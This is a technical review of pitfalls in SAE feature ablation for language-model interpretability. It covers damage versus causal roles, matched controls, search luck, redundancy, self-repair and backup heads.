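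On the pronoun task, changes that depended on planted units were closer to ordinary activations than genuine changes were, by two standard measures of distance. Liu and Chen suggest that hidden pathways let a small edit change the answer, while genuine changes often require a larger edit. Tiwari and colleagues removed features that made up only a small part of the activation, but that alone does not rule out a hidden pathway.

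Planted pathways show that such flips are possible, but not how common they are in practice. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to the values they take on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and checked whether the changed answers depended on values outside that range. For standard patching methods, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on out-of-range values. The exception was a method that had to avoid the main directions of variation in the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task depended heavily on out-of-range values.

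These low rates are encouraging, but the check rarely detects unusual combinations of neuron values when each neuron stays within its usual range. It caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases of this kind, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which single neurons left their usual range. The zero-value defence fails to exclude these same combinations. Liu and Chen also tested patching rather than SAE ablation, so the rates for ablation could be higher or lower.

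### Replacement values that do less damage

If part of an ablation's effect is damage, a better replacement value should reduce that damage. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can harm the model. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one, or can conflict with the rest of the activation in a way that never occurred in training.

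To isolate deletion, they replace the component's value with the constant g that minimises

average over inputs x of L(M(x; g), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x; g) is its output with the component set to g, and L measures the difference between them. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input.

No replacement that ignores the input does less harm on average than optimal ablation, which uses the least harmful constant. Any other such method uses a different constant or picks a value at random, so its expected harm is an average over constants and can't be lower than that of the least harmful one. Zero ablation deletes just as much information as optimal ablation, so Li and Janson attribute any extra harm it does to spoofing.

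They tested the method on GPT-2 Small with the same task of choosing between two names. For the median attention head or MLP layer, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as using the component's value from another, randomly chosen input. On this account, almost nine-tenths of the effect of zeroing a typical component was spoofing.

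The gain is probably smaller for SAE features. A feature is inactive on most tokens in a broad collection of text, so the best constant is likely to be close to zero. The difference could be larger if the researcher averages only over inputs on which the feature is active.

Optimal ablation handles the example with a and b well. If a researcher sets a to any constant at least as large as the highest value of b, u stays inactive on every input and no answer changes. The method therefore shows that the model can give the same answers without any information from a, even though the resulting activation may still be off-distribution.

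The best constant can also make flips harder to interpret. Suppose a feature pushes the model towards "True", and the model answers "True" to most statements, as in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. The least harmful constant may then be high, which preserves the "True" answers and flips some of the "False" ones. Zero ablation would push the answers towards "False". Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every value of a component may carry some misleading information.

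Another approach is to repair the activation after the edit. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on a language model's activations, which can then move an edited activation back towards ordinary ones. The paper applies this to steering, where researchers push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. For ablation, the repair could undo the edit. If a and b always occur together, an ordinary activation has both or neither, and the answer in the example is the same in both cases.

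## Which checks separate a causal role from damage and from a lucky search?

A flip can mean that the model normally relies on the removed features. But the ablation may also have damaged the model in a way that happens to change the answer, or the researcher may have tried so many sets of features that one was likely to flip it by chance. Several checks can make damage or luck a less likely explanation, but each misses some cases.

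### Checks on the ablated run

A researcher who passes on the decoded sum should first check whether the SAE changes the answer without any ablation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) uses this unedited run as the baseline for every ablation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same baseline to measure how a feature changes the logits. The baseline and the ablated run then both lack the reconstruction error, so its loss alone can't explain a difference between them.

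A flip can still depend partly on that error. In the two-dimensional worked example, removing feature 1 flipped the answer only if the error was missing too. Hoang and colleagues avoid this problem in their accuracy tests by adding the error back after the ablation.

Researchers also check whether the ablated model still gives a permitted answer. If it does, that shows only that the last layers received input they could turn into such an answer. A hidden pathway can provide this input if it feeds into the same later computation as an ordinary pathway.

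For example, when GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, attention heads in the late layers copy one of the names to the output, and a signal about the order of the names determines which one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* measured how much one MLP layer contributes to that signal. The layer normally plays almost no part in the task, but patching along the trained direction made it contribute a strong signal for the opposite order. The heads still copied a name from the sentence as usual, so the output looked normal even though the MLP layer's contribution was abnormal.

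KL divergence and the size of the edit both measure how much the ablation disturbed the model. A small KL divergence doesn't rule out mild damage, so it helps to ablate the same features on unrelated text where they are also active. If the output changes about as much there, the features probably serve some general purpose, and the flips are weak evidence that they play a role in the behaviour under study.

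Measuring the size of an edit is complicated by overlap between features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, define a feature's share of the decoded sum x̂ as

weightᵢ = fᵢdᵢ · (x̂ − b) / |x̂ − b|²

The weights of all active features add up to 1. In the worked example they are 0.70 and 0.30. Dividing each contribution's length by the length of the sum would instead give 0.74 and 0.37, which add up to more than 1.

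A small edit can still activate a hidden pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that copying one direction from another input never moves the activation further than copying the whole activation would, so the edit's size can look normal even when this happens. Size is more useful for comparing two ablations, as in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment.

### Why random features are a weak control

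To show that the chosen features matter more than others, researchers also ablate a control set. A random draw from the dictionary is the easiest control, but it is nearly useless because it rarely includes active features. Suppose 80 of 16,384 features are active on an input. A random set of 16 contains 16 × 80/16,384 = 0.08 active features on average, and about 92% of such sets contain none, so ablating them changes nothing. This probably explains why random sets flipped so few answers in that experiment.

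Drawing the control from the active features is fairer and can reverse the conclusion, as it did for Nourbakhsh and colleagues' edits at the last token.

Hoang and colleagues used a stricter control in a study of in-context learning, where a model picks up a rule from its prompt. In one task, Word Content, the prompt assigns labels to groups of arbitrary words. For example, a list containing "produce" and "smell" gets the label "find". The model must then label a new list that mixes one of these groups with unrelated words.

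The researchers kept only prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly, 50,000 for each task. They selected the features of a layer-12 SAE that were active at the last token on at least 90% of the prompts and were consistently active across groups of prompts with different rules. They then removed all the selected features together at that token. As a control, they removed the same number of other features with similar activation frequency and average strength, and repeated this with 20 different control sets.

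The table shows the results for an SAE that keeps only the k largest strengths (TopK) and one result for an older type (ReLU). The last column gives the mean and standard deviation over the 20 controls.

| Task | SAE | Features removed | Accuracy | Accuracy with matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Content | TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% ± 4.0 |
| Completing invented rules | TopK | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% ± 1.8 |
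| Copying from a sequence | TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% ± 1.1 |
| Translating words | TopK | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% ± 0.6 |
| Copying from a sequence | ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% ± 0.4 |

Accuracy starts at 100%, so the drop in accuracy equals the flip rate. Removing the nine Word Content features flipped 81.6% of the answers, compared with an average of 6.4% for the controls. Given the controls' average and spread, none of the 20 control sets can have lowered accuracy below about 76%. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than the average control did in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, though sometimes only slightly, as the last row shows.

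This is much better evidence than a comparison with random features. A lucky search is also unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers chose features by when they were active, not by how removing them changed the answer.

However, the matching is probably imperfect. Every feature that passed the selection rule went into the tested set, so the controls had to come from features that failed it, most of which must have been active on fewer of the task's prompts.

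Matching on activity also doesn't rule out damage to something general. A feature that is active at the end of almost every prompt may help the model produce answers of any kind. The reported overlap between the TopK sets implies that four of the five copying features are also among the nine Word Content features. Hoang and colleagues suggest that such shared features support in-context learning in general. Ablating them on ordinary text would help show whether their role is even broader. Hoang and colleagues also note that the result doesn't show that each feature is necessary by itself.

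### How a search finds flips by luck

Many studies try far more than one set. Suppose 1% of candidate sets flip a given input for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. If a researcher tries 200 independent sets, the probability that at least one flips the answer is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

A pool of 20 features contains 1,350 sets of one, two or three features. Even if only 0.1% of sets flipped the answer by accident, there would be a 74% chance of finding at least one by testing them all, assuming the sets were independent. In practice, sets that share features tend to have similar effects, so the true chance is usually lower, but it is hard to know by how much.

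A flip found by a lucky search is still a real effect, because ablating the same features will flip the same input every time. But finding it is poor evidence that those features have a special role.

If one set of features is supposed to work for many inputs, the researcher can choose it on some inputs and test it on others. Suppose 200 independent sets each have a true flip rate of 5%, and the researcher tries each on 20 inputs. There is a 96% chance that at least one set flips the answer on four or more inputs, an apparent flip rate of at least 20%. On new inputs, that set will flip only about 5% of answers.

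The new inputs should differ clearly from the old ones. Makelov and colleagues tested their edits on a sentence template, names, objects and places that did not occur in the training data. But held-out inputs do not rule out damage, because ablating a set of features that reliably breaks the model will flip new answers too. If the set was chosen separately for each input, the researcher can at best repeat the ablation on rewordings of the same question.

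When a search chooses which set of features to ablate, the fairest control is to repeat the whole search with features that should not matter. The control pool should have as many features as the original pool, with similar activity, and the search should get the same number of attempts. If the search flips the answer on 90% of inputs with the original pool and 70% with the control pool, most of its success does not depend on the features being tested. The sizes of the sets should also be compared, because the search may flip just as many answers with the control pool but need to ablate more features to do so.

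### Random dictionaries and untrained models

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the whole dictionary. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. They then tested these SAEs on an editing task that includes a search. A learned mask selects which feature strengths to copy from one city's name to another's. The goal is for the model to place Paris in Japan, for example, but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

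| SAE | Editing score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Feature directions kept near their random start | about 0.73, at most 0.78 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.63 |
| Feature directions fixed at random values | 0.57–0.62 |

They conclude that a good editing score is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

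The comparison is less damaging than it looks. An edit that changed nothing would preserve all the other facts and so score about 0.5. Above that baseline, fixed random directions achieve only about a third to a half of the trained SAE's gain.

The SAE that matched the trained one is also not very random. Training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above, so it could reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start. A direction drawn uniformly at random in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction.

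Searching a random dictionary is a much stricter control than using a few inactive features, because these dictionaries have 73,728 features and some will suit the task by chance. In a similar control for their own editing test, Makelov and colleagues found that an SAE with frozen random directions did significantly worse than the trained one.

A researcher can also replace the model or the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer. CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, reported that DAS finds effects even in a newly initialised model. That model has learned nothing, so the effects must come from training the direction.

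CausalGym also includes a control task with arbitrary labels, and subtracts each method's score on it from the score on the real task. Before the subtraction, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. After it, DAS did no better than copying on the median task at seven of the nine model sizes. Much of its apparent advantage therefore came from its ability to produce whatever answer it was trained to give. An untrained model is a rougher control for SAE ablation, because its activations are different and the researcher would have to train a new SAE on them.

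### Agreement between rankings

Xie and Al-Moubayed found that a set of features can look misleadingly convincing when several ranking methods select it. They trained probes on the SAE features in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small to predict whether a film review is positive. They then ranked the features with two gradient-based methods and with SHAP, which averages each feature's contribution to the probe's score over all possible orders of adding the features.

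To measure the real effects, they set a feature to zero or increased its strength, and recorded the change in logit("wonderful") − logit("awful") relative to the unedited SAE run. They did this on reviews they had not used to train the probes or choose the size of the increases.

For a nonlinear probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers also measured effects by increasing one feature at a time at the last token. The rankings correlated with the size of these effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

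These rankings explain the probe's score, not GPT-2's output. The result therefore doesn't count against gradients taken through the language model itself, which predicted the direction of most ablation effects in Guo and colleagues' experiments. But it does show that three methods can agree because they analyse the same probe, even if the model depends on other features.

The study also shows how inactive features can distort a comparison. With a linear probe, SHAP scores computed for each review had an average correlation of 0.41 with the size of ablation effects, compared with −0.27 for scores averaged over all reviews. But many features with high average scores were inactive in the review being tested, so ablating them did nothing. When only active features were compared, the per-review scores lost their advantage, with a correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.29 for the averaged scores.

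Finally, the researchers made known changes to the text, either adding a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleting a sentence's only sentiment word. They then measured how well SHAP's ranking separated the features whose strength had changed from the others, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for deletions, even though GPT-2's output had moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. A test like this is worth running before relying on any ranking, because it shows whether the method can find a known difference.

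### Using values from a contrasting input

Patching ablation replaces each feature's strength with its value on a contrasting input, so each value is one that occurs normally, though the combination may not be. The model's answer to the contrasting input is also the answer to expect if the edit works.

Makelov and colleagues built a test on this idea. They take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name, and record the activations xₛ and xₜ. They then subtract some of the first prompt's features (the set R, with strengths fᵢ) and add some of the second's (the set A, with strengths gᵢ) to make the following distance as small as possible:

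|xₛ − Σ fᵢdᵢ + Σ gᵢdᵢ − xₜ|

At most k features can be chosen in total. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, so the search is greedy. Edit accuracy is the share of cases in which the model predicts the same next token with the edited activation as with xₜ itself.

The researchers search for feature changes that bring the activation close to a real one, without using the output to guide the search. The output is therefore a fairer test than it would be if they searched until the answer flipped. They also record the total weight of the features they remove. Otherwise, a dictionary with a separate feature for every combination of names and word order could pass the test even though a single feature swap replaces nearly the whole activation.

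In one experiment, GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. In 90% of cases, exchanging two features in the outputs of seven attention heads gave the same prediction as copying the real activations. Without any edit, the predictions matched in 38% of cases, because changing the starting year often doesn't change the prediction. The edit therefore added 52 of the remaining 62 percentage points, or 84%.

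On the task with two names, exchanging two features from recent types of SAE worked about as well as exchanging features the researchers had built from labelled prompts. An older type of SAE did markedly worse, though it too had been trained on prompts from the task. SAEs trained on general text did worse still, and even exchanging 32 of their features sometimes failed. Most ablation studies use SAEs trained on general text, so the good results may not apply to them.

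### Comparing a part with the whole activation

Copying the whole activation from the contrasting input also gives a reference for the size of an effect. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the logit difference. For small changes, copying the whole activation changes the logit difference by w·Δ, while copying only the component along a unit vector d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). These partial effects sum to w·Δ over a complete set of perpendicular directions. So if copying one component has a larger effect than copying the whole activation, the remaining components must have a net effect in the opposite direction.

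For example, suppose a model's output depends linearly on an activation with weights w = (2, −1), and the activations for two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation from one input to the other changes the output by 1, copying only the first entry changes it by 2, and copying only the second changes it by −1. A search for the largest effect would choose the first entry, or some direction with an even larger effect, although the difference between the inputs normally changes the output by only 1.

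Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a single direction in real models can change the output more than the whole activation does. At one word of a film review in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction changed the output 8.5 times as much as the whole activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the natural effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects.

They recommend reporting the ratio between the effect of copying part of an activation and the effect of copying all of it. If copying a part has an effect but copying the whole activation does not, they advise against concluding that the network uses that location. Some locations matter only together with others, so the researchers also copy the activation along with another region of the same layer and use the larger effect as the reference. The effects of SAE features add up less neatly because SAE directions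 overlap, but a researcher can still make the same comparison.

The comparison detects the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 Small, where copying the whole layer's activation did not weaken the right answer. It does not detect the misleading direction in the three-unit network from the same study, because copying that direction has the same effect as copying the whole activation.

A direction that flips more answers than the whole activation is not necessarily an illusion. In GPT-2 Small's residual stream, patching along one direction flipped 74.8% of answers, while copying the whole activation flipped 54.8%. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* supports a causal role for that direction with separate evidence about how the later attention heads use it.

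### Restoring what the ablation changed

Restoring all the removed features in the same place recreates the original activation, so the original answer has to return whether or not the flip came from damage. If it doesn't, the code has a bug. Restoring the features one at a time, as in the search for minimal ablation sets, also cannot show whether the flip came from damage.

A better test for damage is to keep the features ablated and restore part of a later layer to its normal activity. In the earlier example with features a and b, holding the normally silent unit u at 0 while a is ablated brings back the original answer, so the flip depended on u. Liu and Chen did this with the hidden units they had planted, but in an ordinary model nobody knows in advance which units to hold.

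Restoring a whole class of computations can help identify which ones carry an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their original values while patching a direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this removed 89% of the effect of the layer-10 direction but only 3% of the effect of a layer-2 direction at another word. Ordinary effects can also pass through attention, so the test shows which route an effect takes but not whether the model normally uses that route.

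Researchers can also add the removed features to a contrasting input where those features are inactive. If the model then gives the original answer, general damage is an unlikely explanation, because damage rarely pushes a model towards one specific answer on a different input. A hidden pathway could still be responsible.

| Check | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run the SAE with no edit | The lost error alone caused the flip | The error and the feature caused it together |
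| Valid output | The model broke down completely | Hidden pathways, impaired judgement |
| KL divergence and size of the edit | Wholesale disruption, or a flip due only to a large edit | Mild damage, unusually sensitive directions |
| Random features from the dictionary | Very little, since most are inactive | Nearly everything |
| Controls matched on activity | Any equally active set would do the same | Damage to general functions, search luck |
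| Held-out inputs | The set only suits the inputs used to choose it | Damage that occurs reliably |
| Same search on control features or a random dictionary | The number of attempts explains the flips | Hidden pathways that only the tested features activate |
| Strengths from a contrasting input | A single feature had an unusual value | Unusual combinations of values |
| Copying the whole activation | The effect is larger than the location normally produces | Misleading effects of normal size |
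| Restoring later units | The flip came through the units held at their original values | Pathways that nobody thought to test |

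## What does it mean when the answer does not flip?

If removing a feature leaves the answer unchanged, the feature may play no part in the answer, but there are at least four other explanations. The feature may have been inactive where the researcher ablated it, so there was nothing to remove. Its effect may have been smaller than the margin between the top two answers. Other features, or the reconstruction error, may carry the same information. Later layers may also make up for the loss.

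### Ablations that remove nothing

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, studied SAE features in versions of GPT-2 Small that had to choose between two names. Elimadi set each of the 100 features with the largest attribution scores to zero at the final token of the prompt. This did nothing for 98 of them, because they were never active at that token. Each score summed a feature's contributions at four positions, three of which were names earlier in the sentence, and most of the features were active only at those names.

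Elimadi then ablated each feature wherever it was active among the four positions, and all 100 ablations removed something. If anyone had counted flips in the first version, the average flip rate across the 100 features could not have exceeded 2%, however important the features were.

This mistake is easy to detect because subtracting an inactive feature leaves every logit unchanged. Researchers can record each feature's strength at the ablated tokens and report the inactive ones separately. In a second task, comparing years, 14 to 21 of the top 100 features were inactive where Elimadi ablated them, depending on the model and SAE. Elimadi excluded them from the averages and reported their number.

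The answer may also stay the same because the researcher ablated an active feature too late, after attention had copied its information to another token. This happened in the later layers of Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiment.

### Real effects that are too small

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* shows how a feature can point to important evidence without determining the answer. The classifier sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Its last stage produces one activation vector for each cell of a 7 × 7 grid over the image. The study trained an SAE with 8,192 features on these vectors and selected eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear or cockpits.

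For each feature, the study took the 50 image patches where that feature was strongest, and either suppressed the feature inside the network or blurred part of the image. The table shows averages over the eight features, and the margin is that of the correct class.

| Intervention | Fall in margin | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the feature at one location | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature at all 49 locations | 0.113 | 0% |
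| Blur the feature's patch | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 region around the feature's patch | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 region | 1.106 | 4.5% |

Suppressing a feature everywhere had a measurable effect, but only about as large as that of blurring one random patch. Many of the margins must have been far larger than this effect. For a feature associated with the landing gear of the Boeing 737, blurring the larger region lowered the margin by 5.7 on average but flipped only 4% of predictions.

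The set-up rules out several explanations for why the answer did not flip. The features were active, because the study chose the patches where they were strongest. The reconstruction error can't have preserved the answer, because the study left it out and passed on only the decoded sum. Later layers had little chance to compensate, because only an averaging step and the classifier layers came after the edit. The remaining explanation is that the ablated features had small effects and the evidence was spread over other features, which is also the study's interpretation.

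Suppression at a single location did so little because the classifier uses the average of 49 vectors. An edit to one of them changes the average by only 1/49 of the edit.

The blurring results are weaker evidence about the features, because blurring a region changes every feature there and may also produce an image unlike any in the training data. For a feature associated with fairings under the wing, blurring the region flipped 54% of predictions, but suppressing the feature at all locations left the average margin unchanged to three decimal places. Another region of the aircraft would also be a better control than the random regions, some of which probably contained more sky or runway than aircraft.

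### Two causes that are each enough

When the evidence for an answer is spread over many features, removing any one of them usually has a small effect. But if either of two features is enough for the answer, removing only one may have no effect. Mueller argues that this is a general weakness of ablation, because ablation relies on David Lewis's counterfactual definition of dependence.

Mueller's example, like the boulder story, comes from Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same time, and the bottle shatters. Either rock would have been enough, so the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. By Lewis's test, the shattering depends on neither throw, which is hard to accept. Philosophers call this kind of case overdetermination.

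A small network can behave the same way. Suppose features a and b both have strength 1, a later unit computes v = min(1, a + b), and the answer's margin is 2v − 1.

| a | b | v | Margin | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | yes |

Removing either feature alone changes nothing, but removing both flips the answer. Using a continuous measure doesn't reveal their effect either, because the margin is exactly the same in the first three rows. Attribution scores are zero for both features, since a small change in either has no effect on v. Averaging the gradient while reducing only one feature still gives zero, but averaging it while reducing both together gives each a score of 1, and the two scores add up to the true fall of 2.

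Mueller's first remedy is to ablate combinations of features found by greedy search. But a greedy search that adds the most effective feature at each step would miss this pair, because neither feature appears to matter until the other is gone. A search that starts with all features removed and puts them back would find it.

The second remedy is to add features as well as remove them. If a and b are both absent, as in the last row, adding either one produces the answer. But if the answer needs both features, adding only one does nothing, while removing either one flips the answer. Researchers therefore need both tests. Adding a feature, like removing one, can create an off-distribution activation.

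More varied inputs can also reveal effects that a narrow set of questions hides. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which make the model more likely to name a country. The two may seem interchangeable if they are always active together on the questions tested, but ablating one has a visible effect on questions where only that neuron is active.

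### How common is redundancy?

Mueller concedes that several causes of the same effect in a neural network will often add up, so that each makes a measurable difference. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Continuous measures are better than flip rates at detecting effects that add up, because each effect can be too small to flip the answer.

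Later work suggests that both arrangements occur. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls inputs that can replace one another an "OR gate" and inputs whose effects add up an "ADDER gate". It found both in a circuit for the task with two names. The OR gates mostly joined components in nearby layers, while the ADDER gates spanned the longest distances. If SAE features follow the same pattern, a search of one layer may miss substitutes in the next.

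*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching one component also includes its interactions with others. In GPT-2's circuit for the same task, components that matter only when the rest of the network is in certain states appeared either to have no effect or to be more important than they were.

SAEs can add redundancy of their own. Li points out that a feature in one SAE may correspond to several in another, so Li tried to rebuild features from up to eight features of a second SAE. When several features share the information this way, ablating one would remove only part of it.

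The reconstruction error can also contain information that no feature carries, as it did in Tiwari and colleagues' test on code. Subtracting features leaves this error in place, so even subtracting every active feature would not remove all the information at that point in the model.

### Backups and chains of causes

In another version of the story, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's rock hits nothing. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption. Only Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, but the outcome still doesn't depend on her throw.

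We can model this with a backup unit that computes w = max(0, b − a), where a and b are the strengths of the two features, and a margin of 2(a + w) − 1. When both features have strength 1, w is 0, so only a supports the answer and the margin is 1. Removing a raises w to 1, which keeps the margin at 1. Removing b also leaves the margin at 1. Removing both lowers the margin to −1 and flips the answer.

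The flips are therefore the same as in the overdetermined network, although b doesn't contribute to the answer in the ordinary run. One way to tell the two networks apart is to remove a while holding w at its ordinary value of zero, which lowers the margin to −1. In the overdetermined network, removing a while holding b at its ordinary value leaves the margin at 1.

When the backup fully makes up for the loss of the first cause, as here, ablating single features reveals neither. Mueller writes that simple ablation would discover the first cause and miss only the backup, which is true if the backup makes up for only part of the loss.

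Mueller's other concern is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. A feature can affect a second feature, and the second can affect the answer, without the answer depending on the first. The story of the hiker and the boulder has this structure. Dependence is sure to carry over if the first feature can bring about every possible value of the second and every path from the first to the answer runs through the second. Mueller thinks single features are unlikely to meet these conditions, because information can take many routes through a network.

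A feature that never flips an answer may therefore still help explain what activates another feature. Marks and colleagues found a feature in layer 3 of Pythia-70M that helps the model continue numbered lists, but their circuit did not show what activates it. Mueller repeated the analysis, targeting that feature's strength instead of the model's answer. This revealed a chain of earlier features, from specific numbers in layer 0 to number sequences in layer 1 and increasing sequences in layer 2.

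### Self-repair in language models

Language models compensate for ablations, though usually not completely. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt, then compared the layer's direct effect (the amount its own output adds to the answer's logit) with the actual fall in that logit.

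After an ablation in the middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the lost contribution to the answer. Some later attention layers added more to the answer than before, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. With 70% compensation, removing a component that adds 3.0 to a margin of 2.0 would lower the margin by 0.9 instead of 3.0, and the answer would not flip.

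Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

One cause was the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Ablation usually shortens the residual stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and

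change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head adds 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as a rough guide.

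This kind of repair distorts measurements of logits, but it can't prevent a flip. Apart from any constant bias, the final normalisation multiplies all logits by the same positive factor, which changes the size of the margin but not its sign.

Another cause was neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. Arguably, the ablation measures the head's contribution correctly and the direct effect of 1.0 is misleading, because the head's net contribution was already 0.3 before the ablation.

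### Backups or counterweights?

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does, and that the compensating components are already at work before the ablation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

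They then set these core neurons to a range of values and measured how much later components contributed to the right answer. For 68 of the 81 components they tested, the contribution E followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

At λ = 1 the core neurons have their ordinary values, and at λ = −1 they have the values from a matching statement with the opposite answer. A component with a negative γ, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, contributes more to the answer as the core's signal weakens. They found 52. If a component were instead a backup that switches on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

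The λ scale also shows that zero ablation can remove more than researchers intend. If a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which is further than an ordinary false statement would move it. If an SAE feature has strength 3 on one statement and zero on the other, setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −1, the same as patching.

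The evidence covers one task at one token, and the researchers chose components whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth. The relationship is linear only between λ = −1 and 1. One of the models is the Gemma model that Tiwari and colleagues used, and its counterweights come after the layer that Tiwari and colleagues edited. Those counterweights may have prevented some flips in that experiment, although the prompts were different.

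*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how backup heads compensate for removed heads in GPT-2 Small. On the task with two names, removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight other heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the main heads but held these eight at their ordinary outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

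In both accounts, ablating the main components reveals how much the others can contribute. The eight heads already contributed something before the ablation, and their contribution grew as the researchers removed more of the main heads. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads from the same circuit and found that seven each followed a straight line with a negative slope.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component while the main components are in place. They therefore measure each candidate's effect before and after removing the main components, and rank candidates by the increase. This method scored 0.94 at finding the eight backup heads, where guessing would score 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

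When they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. The response depended on which heads were missing, not just on how much damage removing them did. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports the same for an image model, where compensation depended on what the missing block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. The method worked less well elsewhere. Across four kinds of mechanism, its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head compensated.

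A gradient-based version scored almost as well on the backup heads, at 0.938, which makes the idea practical for SAEs with thousands of features. If an ablation doesn't flip the answer, the researcher can keep the ablated features out, recalculate the attribution scores, and see which remaining features have become more important.

McGrath and colleagues asked in 2023 whether features show the same effect as layers. The later experiments removed heads, neurons and other components but not SAE features, so their percentages may not apply to them.

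### A stricter test of unimportance

To show that a feature plays no part in an answer, a researcher would have to exclude all these possibilities. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set a standard that comes close. They divide a model's weights into parts, rather than its activations into features. They count parts as unimportant on a given input only if the output stays the same however those parts are reduced, partly or completely, alone or in any combination.

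Each part has an importance g between 0 and 1, and the test may multiply the part by any number from g to 1. A part with g = 1 stays unchanged, while a part with g = 0 can be scaled to anything from zero to its normal size. Nobody can test every combination, so the researchers try random ones and use gradients to search for the combination that changes the output most.

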